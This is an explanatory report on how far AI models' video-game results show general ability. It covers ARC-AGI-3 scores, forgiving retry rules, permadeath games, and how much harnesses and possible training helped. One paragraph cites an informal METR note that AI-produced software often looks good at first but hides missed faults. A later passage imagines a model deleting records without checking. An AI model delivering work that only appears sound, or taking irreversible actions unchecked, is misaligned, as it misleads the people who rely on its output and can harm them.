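with a small bonus for beating the baseline and zero for an unfinished level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 percent, at which point the test normally stops it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

This scoring can make a model that finishes levels slowly look almost as bad as one that finishes none. But it makes a very high score easy to interpret. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, however efficiently it finished them, so a model that averages 99 percent must have finished nearly every level.

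The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so a typical person would not necessarily finish every game.

### Scores near zero in spring 2026

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models at 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40 percent and GPT-5.4 at 0.20 percent. A player who matched the human baseline on the first level of one of every 13 games, and completed no other levels, would have scored about the same as Opus 4.6.

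Two newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize also examined 160 replays of the public games along with the models' reasoning. It used AI coding tools for the first reading, and a person checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model identified what a button did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the button that turned the container by its fourth action and had seen another button pour paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two.

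Because of what they had read, the models also kept mistaking the new games for old ones, including *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, and wasted its actions testing ideas from *Breakout*. Relying on a remembered game helps in *FireRed*, but here a slight visual resemblance was enough to mislead a model.

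Models also won levels while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on this belief was good enough for the first level, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept a version of the belief and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, a famous game that takes many hours, in May 2026. At about the same time, it could do almost nothing in unfamiliar games that people usually play for less than ten minutes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that finishing *Red* shows a general ability to work out what to do.

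The two tests used different harnesses, however. The one for ARC-AGI-3 did little more than tell the model that it was playing a game and should win, and carry its reply over to the next turn so that it could leave itself notes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a richer harness, built by researchers at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game. On another public game, the model scored 0 with or without that harness. The low scores therefore don't prove that these models were incapable of learning any new game, but the richer harness did not reliably help across games.

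### The argument that AI cannot play new games

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from failures of this kind. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* explains their reasoning, which covers three ways of building a game-playing system.

Systems that learn by trial and error can become superhuman at one game, but they need millions or billions of simulated plays, and rearranging objects or changing colors can ruin their performance. Systems that search through possible moves, as chess programs do, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have broad knowledge, but Togelius and colleagues think their successes in famous games often depend on harnesses engineers built for those games. In their paper, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they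 expect "almost certain failure" in an unfamiliar game.

Togelius and colleagues attribute the models' poor play to learning mostly from text, seeing few sequences of game situations and actions, and having no good way to build up knowledge over a long period of play. Models do better at programming, which the researchers regard as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback from tests, because developers have given them an enormous amount of training in it.

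They also propose a test in which a system must be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without having trained on them, after about as much practice as a person needs. In the passage that Popular Science quotes, they call this a challenge that "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

The evidence at the time supported these objections, although some of it came from weak models. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), Togelius and his co-authors ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 540 levels from 118 simple games, and it failed most of the levels. They also tested nine models on a smaller selection. Togelius said of large language models, "They absolutely suck. All of them," in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

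*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test that Togelius and colleagues propose, and used better models. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Steam and the App Store, and people tested these versions and helped correct them. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played each game for two minutes of game time. The game paused every second so that the model could think. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of 106 people who also played for two minutes.

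The best model reached 8.5 percent of the median human score. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so very low scores reduce it sharply. Suppose a model reaches 20 percent of the human score on 65 games and close to zero, which the researchers counted as 1 percent, on the other 35. Its ordinary average would be about 13 percent, but its geometric mean would be 7 percent. The actual results followed a similar pattern. Models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 percent of the games, made some progress in the rest, and beat the median person in a few easy ones. They were weakest in games that required memory, planning or working out the rules.

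### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the second half of 2026. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 percent, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had held the previous record of 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the benchmark.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings.

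| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The provider's harness let Astra keep more of its own earlier thinking, but did not give it the rules of any game or a strategy for finding them. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting with this memory and between 17.5 and 62.7 percent without it, which suggests that its main difficulty in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had learned. Opus 5 may have had the same difficulty. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 finished every level in Strands' own general-purpose harness, though this result and the official 30.2 percent may not cover the same games.

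At the max setting in the provider's harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. A model that tried every possibility could not have done this. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people even after it began to finish the games, and acknowledged that this was not true of Astra.

The replays are evidence that Astra worked out rules. It recorded positions, unfinished plans and the effects of each control in a compact notation it invented as it played, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where the foundation let it run code, it wrote a program to solve mazes in one game, added programs for combat and patrolling guards as those appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened.

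Action efficiency measures how much experience a player needs but not how much thought, so a model can consider a move at great length without losing points. The human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games. The 99.9 percent result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus bonuses. These figures matter when comparing the price of AI and human work, but they do not show whether Astra had memorized the games. The games' secrecy rules out memorized solutions, although Astra could still have practiced on similar games.

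### How far this answers Togelius and colleagues

The claim that language models face "almost certain failure" in unfamiliar games no longer holds in general. Astra had never seen these games and received no instructions, yet it finished nearly all of them with less experience than a typical successful person needed. It used a harness that engineers had not built for any particular game. The result also counts against part of the proposed explanation, since Astra gathered and refined knowledge as it played.

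Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the challenge that Togelius and colleagues set. Popular commercial games can take tens of hours, often run in real time, and may have large worlds and goals that are hard to define. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short and turn-based, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize accepts that these games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Ashok and colleagues consider even Game Boy games much more complex than those in ARC-AGI-3.

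Togelius and colleagues ask for strong play in games that are both long and unfamiliar to the models. The milestones in commercial games don't meet that standard. *Portal* and *Minecraft* are long and complex, but both are more than a decade old and players have written about them in great detail. The public evidence of strong play in unfamiliar games comes from short games.

### Why the results differ

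Fable 5 wandered around a ROM hack and Gemini-3.6-Flash never left the first town, while Astra mastered dozens of new games. The simplest explanation is that Astra is a stronger model. Fable 5 predates the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. It finished *FireRed* in June 2026, and the ARC-AGI-3 record a month later was still 7.8 percent, so Fable 5 cannot have scored higher than that. Its results in the hack and on ARC-AGI-3 both suggest that it was much better at games it had read about than at games it had not read about.

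If model strength is the whole explanation, Astra should also do well in a game like *Brown*. Three differences between the games give some reason to doubt that it would.

One is length. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, while the hack's prologue alone takes a person more than 40 minutes. In a long game, something the player saw hours ago can matter later, as the Pokémon Center did for Fable 5. Astra's scores in the standard harness show that losing track of earlier findings can lower performance even in a short game. OpenAI's memory features solved that problem over a few levels, but they might not solve it over 60 hours.

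The games also differ in how much the player can see. Ashok and colleagues point out that ARC-AGI-3 shows the player the whole board on every turn. Pokémon shows only a small area around the character, so the player has to remember or record everything outside it. Fable 5 failed to do this when it could not find a building it had already seen. This problem hardly arises when the whole world fits on the screen.

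The pictures also differ. In ARC-AGI-3, every object occupies exact cells on a grid, which the model can refer to by coordinates. In a vision-only Pokémon harness, the model has to judge from a drawing whether a tile is a path, a ledge or a wall. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed just under half of the short tasks that Ashok and colleagues set in Game Boy games, often because it misjudged where things were. A model that reads the screen badly will also explore badly, whether or not it could work out the rules.

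Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. Hu plans to run *FireRed* with its map secretly rearranged, which would change the value of the remembered route but keep the graphics, the length and the small field of view the same. The other experiment would test GPT-6 Astra, or a newer model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, on *Brown* or the Team Rocket hack. No such run seems to have been published by early December 2026. If Astra finished either game at a reasonable pace, memorization would be a poor explanation for its success in *Portal*. If it wandered as Fable 5 did, the cause would more likely be the game's length, hidden map or graphics than an inability to learn new rules, because Astra has already learned new rules in ARC-AGI-3.

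## Forgiving rules and unlimited retries

A model that has never seen a guide to a game can still finish it while playing badly, if the rules limit the consequences of mistakes. One critic made this argument about Pokémon in an online discussion in 2025. Players can't lose a badge or undo a win over a boss, so anyone with a fair chance of blundering through each challenge will "fail upwards" to the end. The critic also thought that Pokémon tests whether players can solve a series of separate challenges, but not whether they can break a long task into such challenges, since the designers have already done that.

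The argument relies on four features of the rules:

- Players keep their progress. A badge or a win over a boss stays with them for good.
- Retries cost very little. When every Pokémon in the party has fainted, the player reappears at the last Pokémon Center they visited, as *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and can walk back and fight again.
- There is no deadline, so a player can spend an hour or a month in one cave.
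- The designers have divided the game into stages, with eight badges to collect before the final battles.

*Portal* has much the same structure, because the player goes through rooms in a fixed order and returns to a recent save after dying. *Minecraft* gives players less help, since it doesn't lay out a route to the dragon and players drop their items when they die.

Some game stages don't come with directions, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never spoke to Bill in *Pokémon Red*, and the agent in *Pokémon Brown* never left its first town, although both had unlimited retries.

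### What free retries do to the odds

Suppose a game has 50 stages, and a strong player passes a stage on 90 percent of attempts and a weak player on 50 percent. Suppose each attempt is independent of the others.

With free retries, both players always finish. The average number of attempts per stage is one divided by the chance of passing, so the strong player needs about 56 attempts on average for the whole game and the weak player about 100. If a single failure ends the game, a player must pass all 50 stages in a row. The strong player does this about once in 200 games, and the weak player about once in 10¹⁵.

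Many games and jobs fall between these extremes, because only some failures are fatal. Let *s* be the chance of passing on one attempt and *d* the chance that a failure is fatal. An attempt ends in a pass with probability *s*, in a fatal failure with probability (1 − *s*)*d*, and otherwise in another try. The chance of eventually passing the stage is therefore

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

and the chance of finishing the game is this number raised to the 50th power.

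| Rule | Strong player finishes | Weak player finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Free retries, no limit | Always | Always |
| Free retries, at most 70 attempts in all | Almost always | About 1 time in 4,500 |
| 5% of failures are fatal | 76% | 9% |
| Every failure is fatal | 0.5% | About 1 time in 10¹⁵ |

If players can retry without limit or penalty, a weak player and a strong one both always win, so a win is no evidence of ability. If 5 percent of failures are fatal, a win multiplies the odds that the player is strong by almost nine. If every failure is fatal, a win is overwhelming evidence of ability, but a tester might watch a strong player for months without seeing a win.

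A limit of 70 attempts also separates the players well, even though no failure is fatal and the limit is a quarter more than the strong player needs on average. The lack of a deadline therefore matters as much to the objection as retries without penalty do.

Retries can help real players more or less than the independence assumption predicts. Players' chances can improve with practice, and in Pokémon they can improve without any learning, because the player's Pokémon gain experience from the opponents they defeat. But a player may also have a blind spot that makes every attempt at a stage fail in the same way. If there is a 5 percent chance of a blind spot at each of 50 stages, only about 8 percent of players will finish, however many retries they get. Finishing a game is therefore evidence that the player could get unstuck, even if it isn't evidence of much skill on each attempt.

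Models don't reliably learn from retries. Epoch AI had several of them play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook and a card database, encouraged them to take notes, and told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21.

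### Players that press buttons almost at random

If Pokémon's rules are forgiving enough for weak players to finish the game, a player with hardly any plan should be able to finish it too. Two famous runs suggest this is true, though the player had help in both.

The first was Twitch Plays Pokémon. In February 2014 an anonymous developer streamed *Pokémon Red* on the video site Twitch and let anyone control the character by typing commands in the chat. About a million people took part. They saw the game 20 to 30 seconds late, so even sensible commands arrived too late. Hilliard (2014) reports in *After 16 Days, Twitch Has Finally Defeated Pokémon* that the crowd finished after 16 days, 7 hours and 50 minutes. That is about 392 hours, or 15 times as long as an average player needs.

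It is also slightly less than the 406 hours that Gemini 2.5 Pro took to finish *Pokémon Blue*, the twin version of the same game. The comparison favors the crowd, because a model spends most of its time thinking between commands, while the crowd could make the character act about once a second.

The crowd did not play randomly, and it did not succeed under the original rules. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019) reports that the crowd got stuck in a movement puzzle for almost 24 hours on the sixth day. The developer took the stream down and added a system that tallied votes and carried out the most popular command every few seconds. After protests, the developer let the players choose between voting and the original rules. According to Hilliard, voting was crucial in some of the harder sections.

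At an earlier obstacle, the game did take progress away. On the third day the character had to walk along the top of a ledge, and one press of "down" dropped it off the edge and forced it to start the path again. A single player can cross the area in under two minutes, but the crowd needed more than 15 hours. The researchers simulated a crowd in which every player sent the best command for the character's position 25 seconds earlier. That crowd repeated the same loop and never got out, so retries did not help it. Adding random button presses made retries useful. When 1 percent of the players pressed buttons at random, the crowd escaped after nearly 3,000 hours on average, and it did best when about 40 percent did so.

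Fish played the second run. In 2020 a Japanese office worker who posts as Mutekimaru Channel pointed a camera at a tank of bettas and assigned a button to each area of the water. The fish finished *Pokémon Sapphire* after 3,195 hours, about a hundred times as long as a person takes. Automaton's *A group of fish playing Pokemon Sapphire finally beat the game* (2020) says that the owner intervened when the fish could not have progressed otherwise. It doesn't say how often, so the run doesn't prove that fish could have finished the game alone.

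The battles show how the fish could keep losing and still progress. They took 84 hours to beat one gym leader, after losing nine times in a row. They lost 15 times on the way to the champion, the last opponent, and won that battle while their owner was asleep. By then their Pokémon were 10 to 15 levels above the champion's, as SoraNews24 (2020) points out, so months of aimless fighting had made up for the lack of tactics.

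Both runs also survived permanent losses. A fish accidentally released the team's strongest Pokémon, and the Twitch crowd released twelve on a day its members called "Bloody Sunday", according to SiliconANGLE (2014). The players could not get these Pokémon back, but they could catch and train others. Irreversible errors in *Pokémon* seldom prevent the player from finishing.

A third experiment on the same game went very differently. Since October 2021, a streamer has used the digits of pi to play *Sapphire*, with each digit determining one button press per second. Bulbapedia's *Pi Plays Pokémon Sapphire* records that the character took about 74 hours to reach the first road and nearly 18 days to reach the next town. By January 2025, after roughly nine times as long as the fish had played, the character had got no further than a fight in Petalburg Woods, which comes before the first badge.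 Its starting Pokémon was by then above level 80 and far stronger than it needed to be.

The difference between battles and navigation explains much of this. A team that keeps fighting grows stronger even if no one is directing it, but a character that moves at random doesn't get steadily closer to the next town. Random steps take on the order of *n*² moves to cover a distance of *n* tiles, and a wrong turn can undo hours of progress. A fish may have done better than the digits of pi because it stays in one part of the tank for a while and so holds one direction longer. It also had an owner who could step in.

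The rules of Pokémon are much more forgiving of bad fighting than of aimless walking. Winning a gym battle on the tenth try is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability. Crossing the whole map without outside help is stronger evidence, because three years of random button presses could not do it, although the model may have relied on a memorized guide.

### Games in which death is permanent

Some games don't allow free retries. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game from the 1980s, a player whose character dies has to start over. Winning requires descending more than 50 levels and often takes tens of thousands of actions, and most players never do it.

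*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a scoring system from BALROG, a benchmark of games for language models. The score depends on how deep the character got and how experienced it became. A score of 20 percent means that 20 percent of human games that reached the same point were eventually won, not that the model would have won 20 percent of the time.

The highest score for a single game on BALROG's public leaderboard was 20.6 percent, from the best of five attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. But part of the gap probably comes from poor memory rather than fatal mistakes, because the leaderboard's harness shows a model only its last 16 observations and gives it no tools.

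Fox and colleagues gave the models a better memory, using a harness that writes every observation and action to a log the model can search with code. With the log, the older GPT-5.6 reached 25.7 percent in its best first game. The researchers then let each model play five games in a row with the same random seed, keeping the log after each death. The best of the five games averaged 24.5 percent for GPT-5.6 with the log and 13.5 percent without it. For Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3 and 5.1 percent. The highest score in any game was 40.8 percent, well short of a win.

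Extra lives helped even without the log, since the best of five games is usually better than the first. The log roughly doubled the result because the model could also learn from how it had died. This is more encouraging than Epoch AI's finding for *Earthborne Rangers*. Using the same seed may have made learning easier, because facts learned in one game could apply to the next.

Models do much better at *Slay the Spire*, where the player climbs a tower by winning card battles and returns to the bottom after dying. Progress was fast in 2026. *Slay the Spire 2* came out in March, and the blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes an early test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The harness gave them the full game state as text, so they did not have to read the screen. In four games with a character new to the series, they never beat the first boss.

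Playing a character from the original game, Opus 4.6 reached the second boss, a giant sandworm. The sandworm started a countdown from four and put cards called "Frantic Escape" into the player's deck. Playing one added a turn to the countdown. The description suggested that something bad would happen at zero. Opus noted that it did not know what would happen and wanted to find out. It wrote, "To be safe, I will not play Frantic Escape", and died four turns later.

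In Pokémon that would have been a reasonable experiment, because the player would have lost the battle, learned what the countdown did and tried again. In *Slay the Spire 2* it ended the run. When a game allows free retries, a model has no reason to weigh the risk before experimenting.

Newer models and better harnesses both improved results in the *Slay the Spire* series. According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic said that Fable 5 reached the final act of *Slay the Spire* three times as often as Opus 4.8. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that DemoEvolve, which revises a model's harness using human demonstrations, raised the average floor reached in the sequel from 18 to 29 at the easiest setting. Chen found that by November the best models were winning most of their games of *Slay the Spire* at the easiest setting.

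This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that models finish games only because the rules are forgiving. If a run consists of 50 equally dangerous stages, the 90 percent win rate at the easiest setting requires surviving each stage 99.8 percent of the time, and even the top rate of 20 percent at the hardest setting requires about 97 percent. A weak player with no second chances would almost never get that far. However, *Slay the Spire* still sets the stages for the player and has no time limit on decisions.

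Having a model play Pokémon with and without retries would make it easier to tell how much they matter. Fans already have rules for this, called Nuzlocke rules. The player may catch only the first Pokémon met in each area, must treat any that faints as dead, and loses the game if the entire party faints. Under these rules, the fish would have been out after the first of their nine defeats by that gym leader, if not before. No language-model result under Nuzlocke rules seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a run would keep the map, graphics and online guides the same, which a comparison with *NetHack* or *Slay the Spire* can't do.

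### Whether counting actions exposes weak play

One reply to the objection is that testers can still compare players who finish a game by counting the actions each one used or measuring what each run cost. In the example with 50 stages, both players finish, but the strong player will usually need about 51 to 61 attempts and the weak player about 80 to 120, so their totals hardly ever overlap.

Players can finish the same game in very different numbers of moves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both finished *Pokémon Red*, but GPT-5 needed about a third as many steps. The Twitch crowd that played the game could have made more than a million moves in its 392 hours. ARC-AGI-3 takes the number of actions into account in its scores.

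This reply largely succeeds for a game that doesn't penalize retries, as long as the runs use the same harness and count actions the same way. It is less convincing when people use the result to predict behavior at work, because counting actions treats every failure as a small delay.

When failures have few consequences, an action count can even rank two players in the wrong order. Suppose a locked door has several levers. A hasty player pulls one immediately, which takes one action and works half the time. A careful player first spends three actions studying the mechanism, then pulls the right lever 99 percent of the time. If a wrong lever does no damage, the hasty player opens the door in two actions on average and the careful player in about four. If each wrong lever does damage that takes 100 actions to repair, the hasty player averages 102 actions and the careful player about five. Scoring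 a Pokémon run by its action count would favor the hasty player, although most employers would prefer the careful one.

### Tests, backups and undo at work

Another reply is that a lot of real work is forgiving too. Programmers save earlier versions of their code, run automatic tests on each change and go back when something breaks. A model that writes a faulty function and fixes it after a failed test has made a mistake no more serious than losing a gym battle. On this view, unlimited retries make Pokémon more like software work than permanent death would.

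This holds for mistakes that somebody notices. A Pokémon player can't miss a defeat, because the game stops the battle and moves the character back to a Pokémon Center. Faults in software are often less obvious. A researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, took a second look at *Slay the Spire* software that AI had produced as a test, and found several moderate problems missed when first scoring it (METR, 2026). Most were problems that might take a while to surface or that only an experienced player would spot. The researcher's impression was that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination. That is one person's judgement in an informal note, and none of the damage was permanent, but nobody could have undone those faults before finding them.

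The earlier formula also applies when tests miss some faults, because a missed fault stays in the product and so has the same effect on the final result as a fatal failure in a game. With tests that catch 95 percent of faults, the strong worker gets all 50 parts right 76 percent of the time and the weak worker 9 percent. With tests that catch 99 percent, the figures rise to 95 and 61 percent. Good tests therefore give a weak programmer much of the benefit that free retries give a weak player, and how far success in a forgiving game carries over to software work depends on how good the tests are.

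Other actions at work cannot be undone at all. Nobody can unsend an email that has reached a customer, make private data secret again once strangers have copied it, or recover a deleted database that had no backup. The harm an error does depends on what the buttons control, and the Pokémon-playing fish are a mild example. Their aimless swimming was harmless when it could only lose battles, but according to a later SoraNews24 headline, they committed "credit card fraud" against their owner through Nintendo's online shop.

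A careful worker who doesn't know what a command will do can read the manual, ask a colleague or try it on a copy first. A model playing Pokémon has little reason to take such precautions, since trying an action is usually the quickest way to learn what it does. A model that would check before deleting a company's records could therefore finish *Pokémon Red* in the same number of steps as one that would delete them without checking.

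## Harness help and tuning for showcase games

In 2025 the people running Pokémon streams could watch a model get lost in a cave, improve the harness and let the model continue, so they deserved some of the credit when it found the exit. Critics call this tuning, but they also use the word when a company trains its model on a game, and sometimes when a company announces only the games its model plays well. These are three separate practices, and detecting each one requires different evidence.

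- An engineer can build a harness around one game's difficulties. The model stays the same, but the game gets easier for it. Anyone can see this in the harness code, and runs with one aid removed would show how much that aid mattered.
- A company can train its model on the game or on close relatives of it. This leaves no trace in the harness code. Outsiders need a statement from the company, or signs that the model plays the showcase game much better than it plays similar games.
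- A company can choose which game to announce. The harness may be bare and the model may have had no special training, but the public hears only about the game that went well. A list of every game the company tried would reveal this.

A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, a company that uses a vision-only harness gives the model very little game-specific help, but it could still have trained the model on the game.

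### The Claude and Gemini streams

In April 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, posted about Gemini's progress in Pokémon, noting that Gemini and Claude were using different harnesses. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) examined that difference. The two models were not getting the same help, so their runs were not directly comparable, even though Gemini appeared to be far ahead after about 68,000 actions, compared with about 215,000 for Claude.

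The comparison below also draws on The Decoder and on *Research Notes*, an anonymous builder's account of running several models on *Pokémon Red* that spring.

| | Claude stream | Gemini stream |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Text describing the state of the game | Selected data, such as position and team |
| Map | Red and cyan squares over the screenshot for blocked and open tiles | Detailed labels over the screenshot, and a text map of explored ground |
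| Finding the way | A tool that walks to a spot the model picks on the screen | A copy of Gemini that plans routes |
| Puzzles | No special helper reported | A copy of Gemini for boulder puzzles |
| Advice | A second Claude that criticizes and helps maintain the notes | A second Gemini that gives guidance |
| Memory | A store of notes | Summaries about every 100 actions |

Gemini's helpers were copies of Gemini, so the model planned its own routes. It also chose when to call the helpers, which The Decoder took as a sign that it could tell routine situations from complex ones. But the engineer had already decided that the game needed a route planner and a boulder specialist. In a long task at work, the agent would have to recognize the need for specialists itself.

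The engineer also kept changing Gemini's harness during the first of the two completed runs described in Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025). That run took about 813 hours. The second used the final harness throughout and took about 406 hours, the figure people usually quote. The second run is better evidence, but it isn't independent of the first, because the engineer had improved the harness by watching Gemini fail in the same game.

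Hu pieced together the public history of Claude's harness on the blog qingze. It covers changes between versions but not how often anyone changed the harness during a run. By the time Opus 4.7 finished *Red*, the harness on Anthropic's stream no longer included the second Claude or a set of hints about reading the screen. It had gained a tool for zooming in and another for storing pictures to compare with later ones.

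### How much the aids helped

*Research Notes* gives some idea of which aids mattered, because the builder ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in nearly the same harness. The builder started from Hershey's public starter kit and added aids while watching the models play.

Some aids did little to help. Claude rarely used the tool for walking to a chosen spot. The models could also draw text maps of an area, but the maps were often nonsense and probably did more harm than good. Another feature marked the tiles the model had already visited, to encourage it to explore new ones. This had only a slight effect until the builder told Claude to use the marks for a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying another. Claude then made a credible attempt to search Viridian Forest this way, but lost confidence just short of the exit.

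Other aids helped more. A line of text naming the character's location stopped the models from making one up, but only after the builder added a stern warning that the text came from the game's memory and was always right. A second model, which offered hints when the first seemed stuck, was useful on balance, although it sometimes picked up a false belief and passed it on. Telling the models that doors are at the bottom of buildings also helped a lot.

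That last aid is easy to miss when comparing harnesses because it is a sentence in the prompt rather than a tool. It is still knowledge about the game that a person supplied after watching models fail.

When all three models used the same harness, the builder was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. These are one person's impressions from few repeated runs, and the builder did not measure the effect of each aid. Still, they suggest that much of Gemini's lead on the streams came from its harness.

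### Nine public harnesses

Viewers can't rely on how a project describes itself. Hu studied how nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses assemble the model's input, and concluded that "vision-only" was mostly a marketing term. Some projects said that the model sees only the screen, as a human would, but pasted coordinates and a map number from the game's memory into every prompt. In one project, the model never received the screenshot and worked instead from what software had read from the game's memory and the on-screen text.

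Anthropic's public starter kit supplies the player's money, badges, coordinates and team, and dialogue read from the game's memory. Only one of the nine harnesses showed nothing but screenshots, and its runs ended after 100 turns because it had no way to keep notes or summaries.

Hu chose the nine projects because they were well known, so the result isn't an estimate for all harnesses and doesn't cover private ones inside AI companies. Hu was also about to present a thinner harness as an alternative. But the projects and Hu's breakdown of each one are public, so readers can check the claim.

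The builders were compensating for the models' poor vision, so Hu doesn't accuse them of laziness. But the result then reflects the engineer's work as well as the model's ability.

### The Jev run of *Pokémon Red*

Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that a system called Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week in September 2026. Jev, made by a company called TypeSafe, is a "decision model" rather than a language model. It takes a description of a situation and a list of options and gives odds for each option. Downing also reports that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends.

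In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the developer, Christian Mathiesen, openly acknowledges another source of help by having the game's Professor Oak explain that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line leads into an advertisement for software that guides people through other companies' products, so Mathiesen had a reason to stress the guide's importance.

This makes it hard to say who played the game. Mathiesen's software turned the game into lists of choices, a guide supplied the direction, Opus 5 helped when the run stalled, and Jev picked from the lists, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to think of its own options. The run therefore doesn't show that Jev is better at long tasks than the chatbots that got stuck in 2025.

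Replacing Jev with a program that picks at random from the same lists could show what Jev contributed. Suppose every list has four options, one of them useful, and a wrong choice wastes only a little time. A perfect chooser needs one try per list and a random one needs four on average, so the random program would also finish the game, in about four times as many choices. If this happened in practice, finishing the game would be weak evidence of Jev's ability, although finishing it quickly might be stronger evidence.

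The same method could test the guide and the coach, but it might not divide the credit neatly. If the run fails whenever Jev, the guide or Opus 5 is removed, each gets 100 percent of the credit by this measure, for a total of 300 percent. In that case, more experiments of this kind would not show which one "really" played.

A better question is which combination showed agentic capability. Jev and Opus 5 together might count as one capable agent if the guide left them enough to work out for themselves, but Jev would not count on its own because it depended on others to tell it where it was going.

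A poker test gives some idea of how Jev does without coaching. *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) gave it the state of a hand, a list of legal actions, and the odds, already calculated. In one hand, Jev held a straight and was given the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush, the stronger hand. In all five trials, Jev judged that it was ahead and bet everything it had.

The five trials used the same hand, so they show one consistent mistake, not a failure rate. Poker also differs from Pokémon in many ways. But the mistake did not come from missing information or from poor arithmetic or long-term planning. Someone who had seen only the Pokémon result would probably not have expected the mistake.

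### What companies have said about training

There is much less evidence about training than about harnesses. In one relevant case, Anthropic disclosed in the system card published with Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on public data from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of visual grid puzzles.

The model had practiced on puzzles of the same type as those in the test. This doesn't mean that it had seen the answers, because ARC Prize keeps other puzzles private for testing, but the practice may have raised its score by more than its general reasoning improved. The disclosure lets readers allow for this.

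A company could train its models in the same way on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or on hundreds of similar games it wrote itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't seem to have said whether they have done this, or whether they train models to play Pokémon. Their silence isn't evidence of either, since companies disclose little about training data in general.

In an account of the Team Rocket run, Hu wondered whether someone had deliberately fed Pokémon material to Fable 5, because its recall of *FireRed* was so precise. It identified the patch of grass that triggers the first scene with Professor Oak and got the Chinese names right. As a motive, Hu pointed to Anthropic's use of Pokémon as a public showcase since early 2025.

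Hu had doubts because of Fable 5's size, and also because GPT and Gemini models have finished games set in the same region. If those models have memorized the region just as well, the more likely source is public text that every company uses. In the earlier post, Hu had said there was no evidence either way.

### A quiz for several companies' models

Hu proposed settling the matter with a quiz on obscure details of *FireRed*, such as which Pokémon a certain boy on Route 3 uses first. Fable 5, GPT, Gemini and several small models that run on a home computer would all take it. If only Claude models knew the answers, special training at Anthropic would become more likely. If every large model knew them and the small ones didn't, size and public text would be enough to explain Fable 5's memory. The quiz would cost almost nothing, but Hu had not yet run it at the time of the post.

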